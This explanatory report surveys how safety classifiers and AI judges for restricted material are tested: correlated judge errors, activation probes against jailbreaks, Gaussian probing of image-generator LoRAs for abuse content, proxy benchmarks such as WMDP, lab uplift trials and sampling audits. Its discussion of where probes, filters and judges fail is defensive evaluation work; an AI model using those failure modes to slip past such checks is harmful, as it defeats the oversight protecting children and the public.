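The more alike the classifier and the model judging it are, the better the classifier looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on ordinary test questions. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against answers known to be correct. For restricted material, getting those answers means asking an authorised viewer, which machine judging was supposed to make unnecessary.

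Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 2.5, and adding more could never raise that above 2.6.

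Using a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and both kinds made mistakes in the same places. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and doubtful human labels. None of these three studies used restricted material, where the judges' errors could overlap more or less.

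Supporters can reply that a probe differs more from a text classifier than two text classifiers do from each other. Cunningham and colleagues found this when they compared how closely the scores agreed on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, and averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's gave the best protection. Combining the two helps against mistakes that arise in reading a conversation, but not against mistakes in the labels, because the probe and the classifiers learned from the same synthetic examples.

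Probes have weaknesses of their own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, found that probes needed little compute but were unreliable when live inputs differed from the training data. For example, probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) took its labels from an AI judge and excluded unlabeled passages from both training and scoring. If those were the difficult passages, the scores are too high. According to the paper, a version for biological weapons would probably need its own training data, policies and tests.

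### Testing an image generator without making an image

Classifiers for abuse images can't learn from synthetic examples in the same way, because in the United States it is a crime to generate CSAM for any purpose. The same law prevents the usual test of an image generator, asking it for prohibited pictures to see whether it produces them. Companies that host AI models therefore can't use this test on *LoRAs*, small add-on files that specialise a generator in a subject or style. Most LoRAs are harmless, but people make some to produce abuse images.

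LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. An image generator contains large tables of weights, and retraining all of them is expensive. A LoRA leaves each original table W alone and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together they hold 16,000 numbers, under 2% as many, so the add-on takes little compute to train and is easy to share.

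In April 2026, Vinith Suriyakumar and Ashia Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues published a way to test an add-on without producing a picture. They worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse (Zewe, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). They call the general problem "evaluation without generation" and their method *Gaussian probing*.

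An image generator normally starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps, guided by the user's description. Gaussian probing uses the noise but gives no description:

1. The tester loads the add-on into the generator.
2. The tester feeds in many samples of random noise.
3. Software records the activations at chosen places in the middle of the generator, at 30 time steps for each sample.
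4. The software averages these records into a single list of numbers that describes the add-on.
5. A simple classifier, which learned from the averages of add-ons with known labels, sorts the list into one of three classes: harmless, adult sexual content or CSAM.

The researchers give the generator no prompt and stop it before it finishes a picture, as Suriyakumar told Zewe. If there are N samples of noise and T time steps, and h(i, t) is the list of activations for sample i at step t, the average is:

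average = (1 ÷ (N × T)) × the sum of h(i, t) over all samples and steps

With two samples, two steps and two activations, the four records might be (1, 4), (3, 6), (2, 3) and (2, 7), which average to (2, 5). A real test with 512 samples averages 15,360 records, each far longer. Each record depends heavily on its input noise, but averaging cancels most of that noise and leaves mainly the effect of the add-on and the generator beneath it.

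Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to search for inputs that separate the classes better than plain noise does, because such a search might steer the generator towards producing CSAM, and a court might treat the search as intent to produce it.

### What Gaussian probing found

The researchers first trained their own add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev on lawful pictures, some harmless and some of adult sexual content. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. Gaussian probing and a simpler method that uses the add-on's weights directly both separated the two kinds of add-on almost perfectly. For two of the generators, the simpler method did better on collections of pictures left out of the training.

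The researchers suspected that the simpler, weights-based method was recognising the collections rather than their content, so they tested whether it and Gaussian probing could tell apart add-ons trained on two different collections of the same kind. A method that responds only to content should fail this test. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing did little better than guessing, while the weights-based method often succeeded. For SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to pick up some differences between collections.

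A test on more than 1,000 add-ons from CivitAI, a site where people share them, supported the suspicion. The researchers scored both methods by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen add-on for adult content gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. At first, Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and raw weights scored 0.920. When the researchers removed an incidental difference in how people had trained the two kinds of add-on, the score for raw weights fell to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.943.

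The last experiment used add-ons made for CSAM. The researchers never held these add-ons, which stayed with authorised bodies that the researchers do not name. About 1,000 add-ons from CivitAI served as the harmless and adult classes.

| Generator | CSAM add-ons | Detected | Noise samples for each | Harmless add-ons flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 512 | under 1% |
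| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 512 | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4 | 4.2% |

The method based on raw weights did much worse here, with AUROC scores between 0.68 and 0.87. Zewe reports that Gaussian probing was "100 percent accurate" at identifying CSAM add-ons, which is true of recall but not of precision. Suriyakumar and colleagues more carefully present the results as evidence that the classes can be separated in their data, not that detection would be near-perfect in use. With samples this small, the true miss rate could be substantial.

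Another reason for caution is that the researchers keep the origin of the illegal add-ons secret, while the harmless and adult ones came from one public site. If most of the illegal ones came from a few makers with similar habits, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the makers. The earlier test on pairs of collections makes this less likely for two of the generators but can't rule it out.

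The false positives matter most for FLUX because FLUX add-ons are so common. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 add-ons on a large hosting platform and found that more than two thirds were for the FLUX family. At a false positive rate of 4.2%, scanning those FLUX add-ons would wrongly flag around 1,800. Security and computing limits kept the researchers to four noise samples for each FLUX add-on, and the rate may fall with more.

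### Reading the add-on without running it

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, go a step further and don't run the generator at all. Their survey shows why platforms can't rely on what uploaders write, since only 21% of the add-ons carried detailed records of their training. Instead they calculate the strongest change that the add-on makes to the generator. In the simplest case, the correction to a table of weights responds to one cue and adds one thing:

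added activations = strength × (match between the input and the cue) × direction

The direction indicates what the add-on contributes to the picture. It stays the same if someone changes the strength or the cue, so a classifier that uses only directions is harder to mislead. The calculation uses ordinary linear algebra and does not require a powerful computer.

The group trained and tested the method only on lawful add-ons, with the apparent age of faces standing in for the illegal subject. The method told children, young people and adults apart with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader test with seven subjects, such as birds and textures, Gaussian probing was slightly ahead, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two gave at least 0.993, so each evidently detects some things the other misses. When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 add-ons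 unrelated to people's ages, it classified none of them confidently. They also built add-ons that looked innocent in ordinary use, and the classifier still recognised most of those that concealed pictures of children.

This seems to contradict the poor results that Suriyakumar and colleagues got from raw weights. They probably did worse because they had very few illegal examples and very long lists of weights, whereas Africa and colleagues had 300 add-ons for age alone and kept only the directions. But detecting children's faces is easier than detecting CSAM. An add-on for drawing children in storybooks should pass, but a detector based only on age would probably flag it.

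### Where someone still has to look

Before a classifier could learn from the 126 illegal add-ons, somebody had to establish that they were made for CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't disclose how this was done, to avoid helping anyone find the files, so outsiders can't check the labels. The researchers acknowledge that the labels for the other two classes are imperfect. Those labels came from descriptions, user reports and software that checked sample pictures for nudity.

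These imperfect labels make some errors impossible to interpret. Gaussian probing classed roughly 2% to 4% of the adult add-ons as CSAM. The researchers suggest that some of these may be illegal add-ons that went unnoticed on CivitAI, in which case the classifier was right and the label was wrong. They recommend a follow-up inspection. The obvious way to do this is to run the add-on and look at the pictures, but that would be a crime if the suspicion were correct. An authorised body might recognise the file or trace the pictures used to train it, but a hosting company can do neither.

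A company could avoid the question by refusing every add-on that the software flags. This seems reasonable even though the evidence is uncertain, because the uploader of a harmless add-on loses little, but the same evidence would not justify reporting the uploader to the police. Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn that automated filtering could drift into censorship without clear policies and human oversight. The need for human oversight does not fit well with the hope that nobody will have to view anything.

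Testing add-ons one at a time can also miss what they make possible together. People can load several into the same generator, which can combine ideas it learned separately, so two add-ons that are each lawful may together make possible something that neither would alone. Neither group tested combinations, though Africa and colleagues list them among the ways real add-ons differ from their own. Suriyakumar and colleagues say their work solves a narrow version of the problem. They do not yet know whether the method can detect what a generator can produce when no one has adapted it, and they ask people who find weaknesses to report them privately before publishing.

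They claim only that such methods may reduce the need for human review, not that they remove it. Companies that already use machine judges tend to keep human reviewers as well. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the practice at Runway, which makes AI video tools. Runway compares uploads with lists of known CSAM, runs a classifier to detect new material, and uses other AI classifiers to catch attempts to generate it. Its staff review everything these systems flag, and the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

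## Whether a test on substitutes says anything about the real material

Africa and colleagues deliberately tested their detector for illegal image-generator add-ons only on lawful ones, because making illegal ones would have been a crime for them. Supporters of such tests argue that harmless data provides the only evidence most developers can lawfully get. Sceptics reply that a score for telling children's faces from adults' faces, for example, measures how well software recognises faces, not how well it detects the abuse images a company wants to block.

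Many researchers accept both points. Africa and colleagues write that their results are "not a guarantee of generalization" to the illegal add-ons. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, lists assessing image generators automatically as an open problem and notes that researchers who look for illegal models to test their methods on may put themselves at risk. So the practical disagreement is about how much a company or regulator may conclude from a good score.

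### When a score carries over

The substitute has to share the features that the system relies on. For example, the raw-weights method that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested did well on lawful add-ons partly because it recognised particular collections of pictures, and it did much worse on illegal add-ons.

The substitute also has to be about as hard to judge as the real material. If the test pictures are clear and the real ones are blurred, the score will be too high even when both show the same kind of thing. The system also has to make the same kinds of errors on both. The nuclear classifier, for example, made no false alarms on synthetic prompts but flagged people discussing the news.

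Suppose that a detector finds every well-lit prohibited picture and half of the badly lit ones. Its developer tests it on 1,000 lawful substitutes, most of them well lit. The real material is mostly badly lit:

| Pictures | Substitutes | Substitutes flagged | Real items | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit | 900 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| Badly lit | 100 | 50 | 800 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

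The developer reports 95% recall on the substitutes, but recall on the real material is 60%. Testing a million substitutes would only measure the 95% more precisely.

An authorised body could correct much of this error without showing anyone a picture. If it told the developer that 80% of the real items were badly lit, the developer could weight the results accordingly:

real recall = (0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 60%

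This works only if lighting is the difference that matters and the detector does equally well on badly lit substitutes and badly lit real items. If it found just 30% of the badly lit real items, its overall recall on the real material would be 44%, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

### Children wearing glasses

An image generator can combine things it has learned separately. If its training data includes both pictures of children and adult sexual content, it may be able to produce abuse images even if it was never trained on one. Child-safety groups, including Thorn, therefore recommend removing pictures of children from training data that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations.

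Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, could not lawfully check whether a filtered generator still produced abuse images, so they checked whether it produced images of a child wearing glasses. The illegal concept combines a child with sexual conduct, and they replaced only the sexual conduct. They chose glasses because these, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child, and because such pictures raise no ethical concerns.

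The researchers first compared more than 20 filters for finding children in captioned web pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one collection, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Applied to billions of images, even this filter would leave millions of pictures of children in the data. The researchers used it on two collections and estimated that about 519,000 pictures of children remained in the larger one, which had 34.3 million pictures.

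They then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, asked each for a child wearing glasses, and had people rate the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With the filtered generators, this chance reached 95% within 12 attempts, or a success rate of about 22.5% per attempt. The filter made the task harder. Raters put the average age of the children at around 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered generators, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still an abuse image.

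The filter did even less when someone could download the generator and train it further, which brought the number of attempts back almost to the unfiltered level. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion was trained. They could not get the generator to draw the character by describing it, but they could after further training. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters give limited protection to generators that a company keeps on its own servers and none to those that anyone can download. Filtering also had side effects. For example, the filtered generators drew mothers as older women, and one became worse at drawing playgrounds.

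The researchers measured the 93.9% directly on pictures of children, but the figure of 12 attempts depends on using glasses as a substitute. Abuse images are more complex than portraits with glasses, and they might be harder for a generator to compose, or easier if its training data contained a great deal of adult content. The test also covered only pictures with faces, many of which did not show the body. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check whether glasses are a good substitute, because checking would be a crime. A more complex substitute might be closer to the real material, but testing it might require training the generators on larger collections of pictures.

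Even in the test with glasses, success was hard to define because the raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child. For abuse images, the relevant standard is what offenders would find useful, and researchers know little about that.

Creţu and colleagues argue that a count of attempts can show that a defence is weak, but may not be enough to show that it is strong. This seems right for their study. The filter was supposed to stop the generators from drawing children, and it didn't, whatever else an abuse image would require. If the filtered generators had never produced a child wearing glasses, that would have been much weaker evidence that they were safe.

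### Testing a detector without any illegal images

Harmless pictures are a poor guide to how many abuse images a detector will find, but they are needed to measure its false positives. In *Computer vision-based CSAM screening*, Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026) used them to measure the false positives of a detector built at the University of León in Spain. The software finds the faces in a picture, estimates each person's age and calculates how likely the picture is to be pornographic. It flags the picture if someone looks younger than 20 and the pornography score is above 0.6.

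The researchers ran the software on four collections that contained no CSAM, so every flag was a mistake. In one collection of 150,646 pictures of sexual acts, it wrongly flagged 452, or 0.3%. The largest collection had 2.2 million pictures in two folders, and the software wrongly flagged an average of 2,103 per folder, or about 0.2% of its pictures. It took about 0.04 seconds per picture in these collections, so it could check a million in roughly 11 hours.

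Both results are useful to a police force with a seized hard drive, but neither measures recall. The researchers say they could evaluate only the false positive rate and made all their adjustments to reduce it. This is risky because almost any change that makes a detector flag fewer pictures can also make it miss more abuse images, which their test could not reveal. For example, the software saves time by clearing one category of pictures without running all its checks. The researchers warn against allowing this in real use, but in their test it could only improve the results.

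The age limit has the same problem. Setting it at 20 instead of 18 should catch more teenagers and wrongly flag more young adults. The researchers could count the young adults but not the teenagers.

Their earlier work on the pornography component also shows that a developer could choose a different model depending on which lawful substitute they used for the same task. On one public collection, the model they chose was 99.97% accurate and a rival 99.60%. On an older collection with low-resolution pictures, the rival scored 95.0% and the chosen model only 86.9%. Morais and colleagues say that the detector needs testing on data supervised by police before anyone relies on it.

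### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

The best-known substitute in biology and chemistry is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that also covers computer security. (WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy".) The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and ask about things close to it, which the researchers call precursors, neighbours and components. For the mustard maker with a secret recipe, a precursor question might ask how to grind the seeds, a neighbour question how to make a milder mustard, and a component question might ask about the vinegar.

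Li and colleagues used several checks to keep dangerous items out:

1. Specialists wrote the questions and flagged any that they thought were sensitive. The team removed these immediately.
2. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.
3. With the help of outside lawyers, the team assessed the whole set against American export controls.

Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions from the public set as too sensitive, which made a rare direct comparison possible. They privately tested two language models on these questions before and after *unlearning*, a procedure meant to erase dangerous knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning reduced the models' scores from 65.5% and 76.3% to about 30%, when guessing would give 25%. Scores on the withheld questions were similar, both before and after unlearning. They concluded that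 the public set is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The comparison is good evidence that the safe questions can stand in for the sensitive ones. But the same project produced both sets in the same format, so a weakness in the format would affect both. The comparison also involved only two models, and with 122 questions each score could easily be off by eight percentage points. It can't show whether someone who knows the answers could make anything.

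Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together. A low score was therefore the informative result, and developers now seldom get one. The four models compared in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions.

Some of those points may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, excluded questions that a model might answer by exploiting the format, and states that the biology set does not measure dangerous capabilities directly. Developers still use the questions, with similar warnings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the 408 chemistry questions but says that differences in score do not directly establish differences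 in the ability to misuse chemistry. Even so, the biology set has become a common proxy for dangerous capabilities, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests.

### From good answers to laboratory work

Two studies of people using 2025 AI models show how much results on question sets can differ from results in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The study had 57 participants, only ten of whom worked on the written and multiple-choice sets.

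In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models during eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

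The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with language models got further through the steps of each task, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is still well below the fourfold gain in the computer study, though the two studies measured different things in different people.

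One explanation is that written advice can't replace hands-on practice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as getting the planning stage right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable plan. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was up to 41%, about twice what it had seemed. Wrong advice caused much of the trouble, especially when people asked vague questions. Exam questions are seldom vague, which may be one reason the models had scored so well on tests.

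Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that current models would not help a novice. It still shows that a model can score high on question sets and yet give little practical help.

Asking experts does not avoid the problem. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the results of a wet lab trial before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to a member of the trial's team writing for METR (2026), the outcome surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. If a question set agrees with expert opinion, both may still be wrong about the laboratory.

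Some newer tests stay closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biology tasks that require software, and the leading models match or beat human experts. It also reports a laboratory trial of one task, in which a robot joined pieces of DNA by following instructions written by a model. The test result matched a real outcome here, but this is a single case, and the robot removed the need for manual skill.

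*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to published methods during real experiments. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many tests use charts and pictures that scientists selected for publication. These may lack the ambiguity of everyday results, and Brazilian police had the same complaint about "magazine-like" bedrooms.

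### Running the same systems on both

The most direct way to settle the disagreement is to test the same systems on both substitutes and real material and publish both sets of scores. Only organisations allowed to hold the real material can do this, but the test need not expose anyone to much more of it, because once analysts have labelled a collection, software can test other detectors on it without anyone opening the files again.

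An authorised body would have to test several detectors on both substitutes and real images to find out how well scores on one predict scores on the other. Suppose it tested ten, and each scored between 8 and 12 points lower on the real images. A developer whose new detector scores 90% on the substitutes could then reasonably expect about 80% on the real images. If the drops ranged from 5 points to 40, the score on substitutes would be almost useless, and it might not even identify the better of two detectors. If the body also published recall separately for different kinds of image, developers could see where their substitutes fall short.

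The few existing comparisons suggest this would be worth doing. The Brazilian room classifiers lost much of their accuracy on police images. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), only the test on illegal add-ons showed how much better Gaussian probing was than the raw-weights method. Africa and colleagues' method has not had such a test.

A complete comparison is impossible in biology because nobody is allowed to test whether a model's advice produces a weapon. The nearest equivalent is to compare question sets with laboratory trials on less dangerous tasks. One proposal from METR is to run such trials about twice a year and use them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a team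 of four spent more than a year on the trial, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

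## How many cases someone must look at to know the error rate

A developer who doubts that a test on substitutes predicts performance on the real material can check the system's live decisions with a sampling audit. The system decides every case, then authorised viewers open a few at random and record which decisions were wrong. From those results, the developer can estimate an upper limit on the error rate among the rest.

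The method has three advantages. The sample comes from the material the system actually handles, so the auditor doesn't have to show that substitutes such as holiday photographs or exam questions resemble it. The auditor also doesn't need to know how the classifier works or guess why it might fail. Finally, the number of checks depends on how low an error rate the company wants to demonstrate, and hardly at all on how much material it handles. Three thousand random checks without an error are good evidence that fewer than one decision in a thousand is wrong, whether the service receives a million items a day or a billion. In a December 2024 consultation, Ofcom planned to use the same principle to check the quality of large test collections, inspecting a random sample when it could not inspect every item.

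An AI judging restricted material can have an error rate below one in a thousand and still miss nearly every prohibited item, because such items are usually much rarer than that.

### An example with ten million items a day

Suppose that a service receives 10 million items a day, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items:

| | Prohibited | Harmless | Total |
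|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. An auditor can estimate it by checking a random sample of 1,000 flagged items, which would contain about nine prohibited ones, enough to put precision between 0.4% and 1.7%. The auditor can then estimate the false positive rate without checking any more items. Almost all of the 10,090 flags are wrong, and the service received 10 million items, so the rate is about 0.1%.

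Recall is much harder to measure, because only about one in a million of the items let through is a miss. If the auditor opens *n* of these items at random, the chance of finding at least one miss is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup>

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3 million. (If all the items came from a single day, about 2.6 million would be enough, because the auditor would be checking a quarter of that day's items.) A reviewer who opened one item every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about 520 working days to get through 3 million.

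To measure recall, the auditor would need to find many misses, not just one. Three million checks would turn up three misses on average, but the number could easily be one or six by chance. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, the auditor would have to find around 100 of them, which means opening about 100 million items.

The proportion of CSAM on a real service can be even lower. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That is 2.7 in every million, compared with nine in every million in the example. If Microsoft's recall were also 90%, an auditor would need about 10 million random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

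### The rule of three

An auditor who finds no errors has still learned something, and a short calculation shows how much. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one for which:

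(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the *rule of three*, if *n* random cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Finding one error raises the 3 to about 4.7, and finding two raises it to 6.3.

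The rule is useful for judging perfect scores. Gaussian probing, for example, detected all 18 of the illegal image-generator add-ons for one generator and all 74 for another. With 18 cases, the rule gives a possible miss rate of up to 17%, slightly above the 15% from the exact equation because the approximation is looser for small numbers. With 74 cases, both methods give about 4%. A detector that missed one illegal add-on in seven would still get a perfect score on 18 of them about 6% of the time. These limits assume that the add-ons were a random selection of those in circulation. If one person had made ten of the 18, the test would be closer to one with nine cases.

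To show that recall is at least 99%, a developer therefore needs about 300 randomly chosen prohibited items with no misses. Collecting them may be difficult, but 300 is a manageable number for an authorised body. The task is harder when the auditor has to look for misses in live traffic instead of starting with items already known to be prohibited.

Suppose the auditor in the example opens 10,000 of the items the system let through and finds nothing wrong. The rule of three puts the miss rate among let-through items below 0.03%. But 0.03% of almost 10 million is about 3,000 misses a day, and with that many misses, the 90 items the classifier caught would be 3% of all prohibited items. A company could therefore honestly announce that experts had checked 10,000 random decisions and found no errors, whether its classifier was catching 90% of prohibited items or 3%.

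### Cheaper ways to find misses

Most classifiers give every item a score, and items that score just below the threshold are more likely to be misses than those that score near zero. An auditor can therefore divide the items into groups, or *strata*, and sample some more heavily than others. Suppose that 100,000 of the items let through score just below the threshold, and that they include eight of the ten misses. One in 12,500 of them is then a miss, so about 37,500 checks within this group give a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is 80 times fewer checks than sampling from all the items let through would need.

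The auditor must also sample the other 9.9 million items and weight the results. If the daily sample is 50,000 items from each group, it covers half of the group near the threshold, so each miss found there counts as two. It covers only one in 198 of the other items, so each miss there counts as 198. On a typical day, the auditor finds four misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, estimates eight in total, and puts recall at 92%. But about one day in a hundred, the sample includes a miss from the larger group. The estimate then jumps to 206 misses, and estimated recall falls to 30%.

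The estimated number of misses is right on average, whatever the classifier's faults, but this method reduces the number of checks needed only if the classifier is seldom confidently wrong. If 50,000 checks in the larger group find no misses, there could still be almost 600 a day in that group. A hundred days of such samples would bring that upper limit below ten a day, even if they included one miss, but only if nothing had changed in the meantime. A classifier is most likely to be confidently wrong about images unlike any in its training data, and those are the images an auditor would most like to know about.

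Ofcom proposed a form of stratified sampling for choosing test data, partly to include more "near-neighbours". These are harmless items, such as adult pornography, that share important features with illegal ones.

A second method is to plant items whose correct labels are known. An authorised body could add 300 confirmed abuse images to the stream and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 270, its recall on them is 90%, give or take three or four percentage points, and nobody has to open a file. Companies can do something similar with conversations, as Anthropic's red teamers unwittingly did for the nuclear classifier.

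The result is reliable only if the planted items are as hard to detect as the images people actually upload. Performance on old police images may not predict performance on new AI-generated ones. The planted items must also be absent from hash lists and training data, or the test measures how well the software recognises known images. In 2024, Ofcom noted that developers might already have trained on much of the available illegal material, so it suggested an additional test on data collected after a developer had submitted its software.

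The third method compares two detectors that work in different ways. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for prohibited items:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

Suppose detector A finds 90 prohibited items, detector B finds 80, and 72 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100, so A's estimated recall is 90%. Reviewers have to open every item that either detector flags, but if B makes about as many false alarms as A, that is around 20,000 items instead of 3 million.

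This works if B is no more likely to find the items A found than the items A missed. Detectors trained on similar data tend to find the same easy items and miss the same hard ones. If 78 of B's 80 items were also among A's, the formula would give a total of 92 and A's recall would appear to be 97.5%. A hash list works very differently from a classifier, but it finds only known material, so using one as the second detector would show only how well the classifier finds known material.

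| Method | Items opened | Prohibited items seen | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of items let through | 3,000,000 | about 3 | Reviewers label correctly |
| Sample near the threshold | 37,500 | about 3 | Most misses score just below the threshold |
| 300 planted items | none | none | Planted items are as hard to detect as real ones |
| Two detectors | about 20,000 | 98 | The detectors' misses are unrelated |

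The table also shows how often each method exposes reviewers to prohibited items. A random sample of items the system let through is almost entirely harmless, so a reviewer could work for months without seeing a prohibited one. Sampling near the threshold makes prohibited items 80 times as common, and many of the harmless items there will be disturbing or very private, since something in them raised the score.

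Better sampling can reduce the number of harmless items reviewers see, but not the number of prohibited ones. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% takes about 100 confirmed misses, however the auditor chose the sample, and someone has to look at each of them. For weapons knowledge, that means reading about 100 dangerous answers. Planting items that authorised viewers have already judged avoids this, but loses the main advantage of an audit, which is testing on the material people are uploading now.

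### Wrong labels, rare kinds and changes over time

These calculations assume the reviewers are always right. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless item in 10,000 as prohibited, an excellent record in most work. In a random sample of 3 million items, that reviewer would report about 300 false misses as well as the three real ones. Estimated recall would be about 8% instead of 90%.

A second reviewer could correct most of the 300, unless both had learned the same wrong rule. The opposite mistake, passing a prohibited item as harmless, is harder to notice. The organisation that audits a classifier often also supplied its training labels. If its analysts wrongly treat some kind of image as lawful, the classifier will let such images through and the auditors won't count them as errors. Auditing a larger sample would make everyone more confident in the error rate without correcting it.

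An overall error rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of material. The ten misses in the example might be all the pictures of children from one ethnic group, or all the pictures from one image generator. Recall would then be 90% overall but zero for that kind. To measure recall separately for ten equally common kinds, an auditor needs about ten times as many prohibited items as to measure overall recall.

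An audit describes only the period its sample came from. Suppose people start uploading 20 images a day from a new generator just after an audit, and the classifier misses all of them. Its recall falls from 90% to 75%. If the company audits every three months, about 1,800 of these images will get through before the next audit. Combining a year of samples makes rare errors easier to find but recent changes harder to see. A company could take a small sample every day and watch for sudden changes, although when misses are as rare as one in a million, even a large change might not show up for months.

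### The error rates that companies report

A temporary EU regulation of 2021 allowed messaging and webmail services to scan for child sexual abuse voluntarily, on condition that they reported their results each year. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app used mainly by young people, sent in reports for 2023 and 2024. The European Commission collected their error rates:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
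|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Successful appeals as a share of all appeals, of which it counted none |
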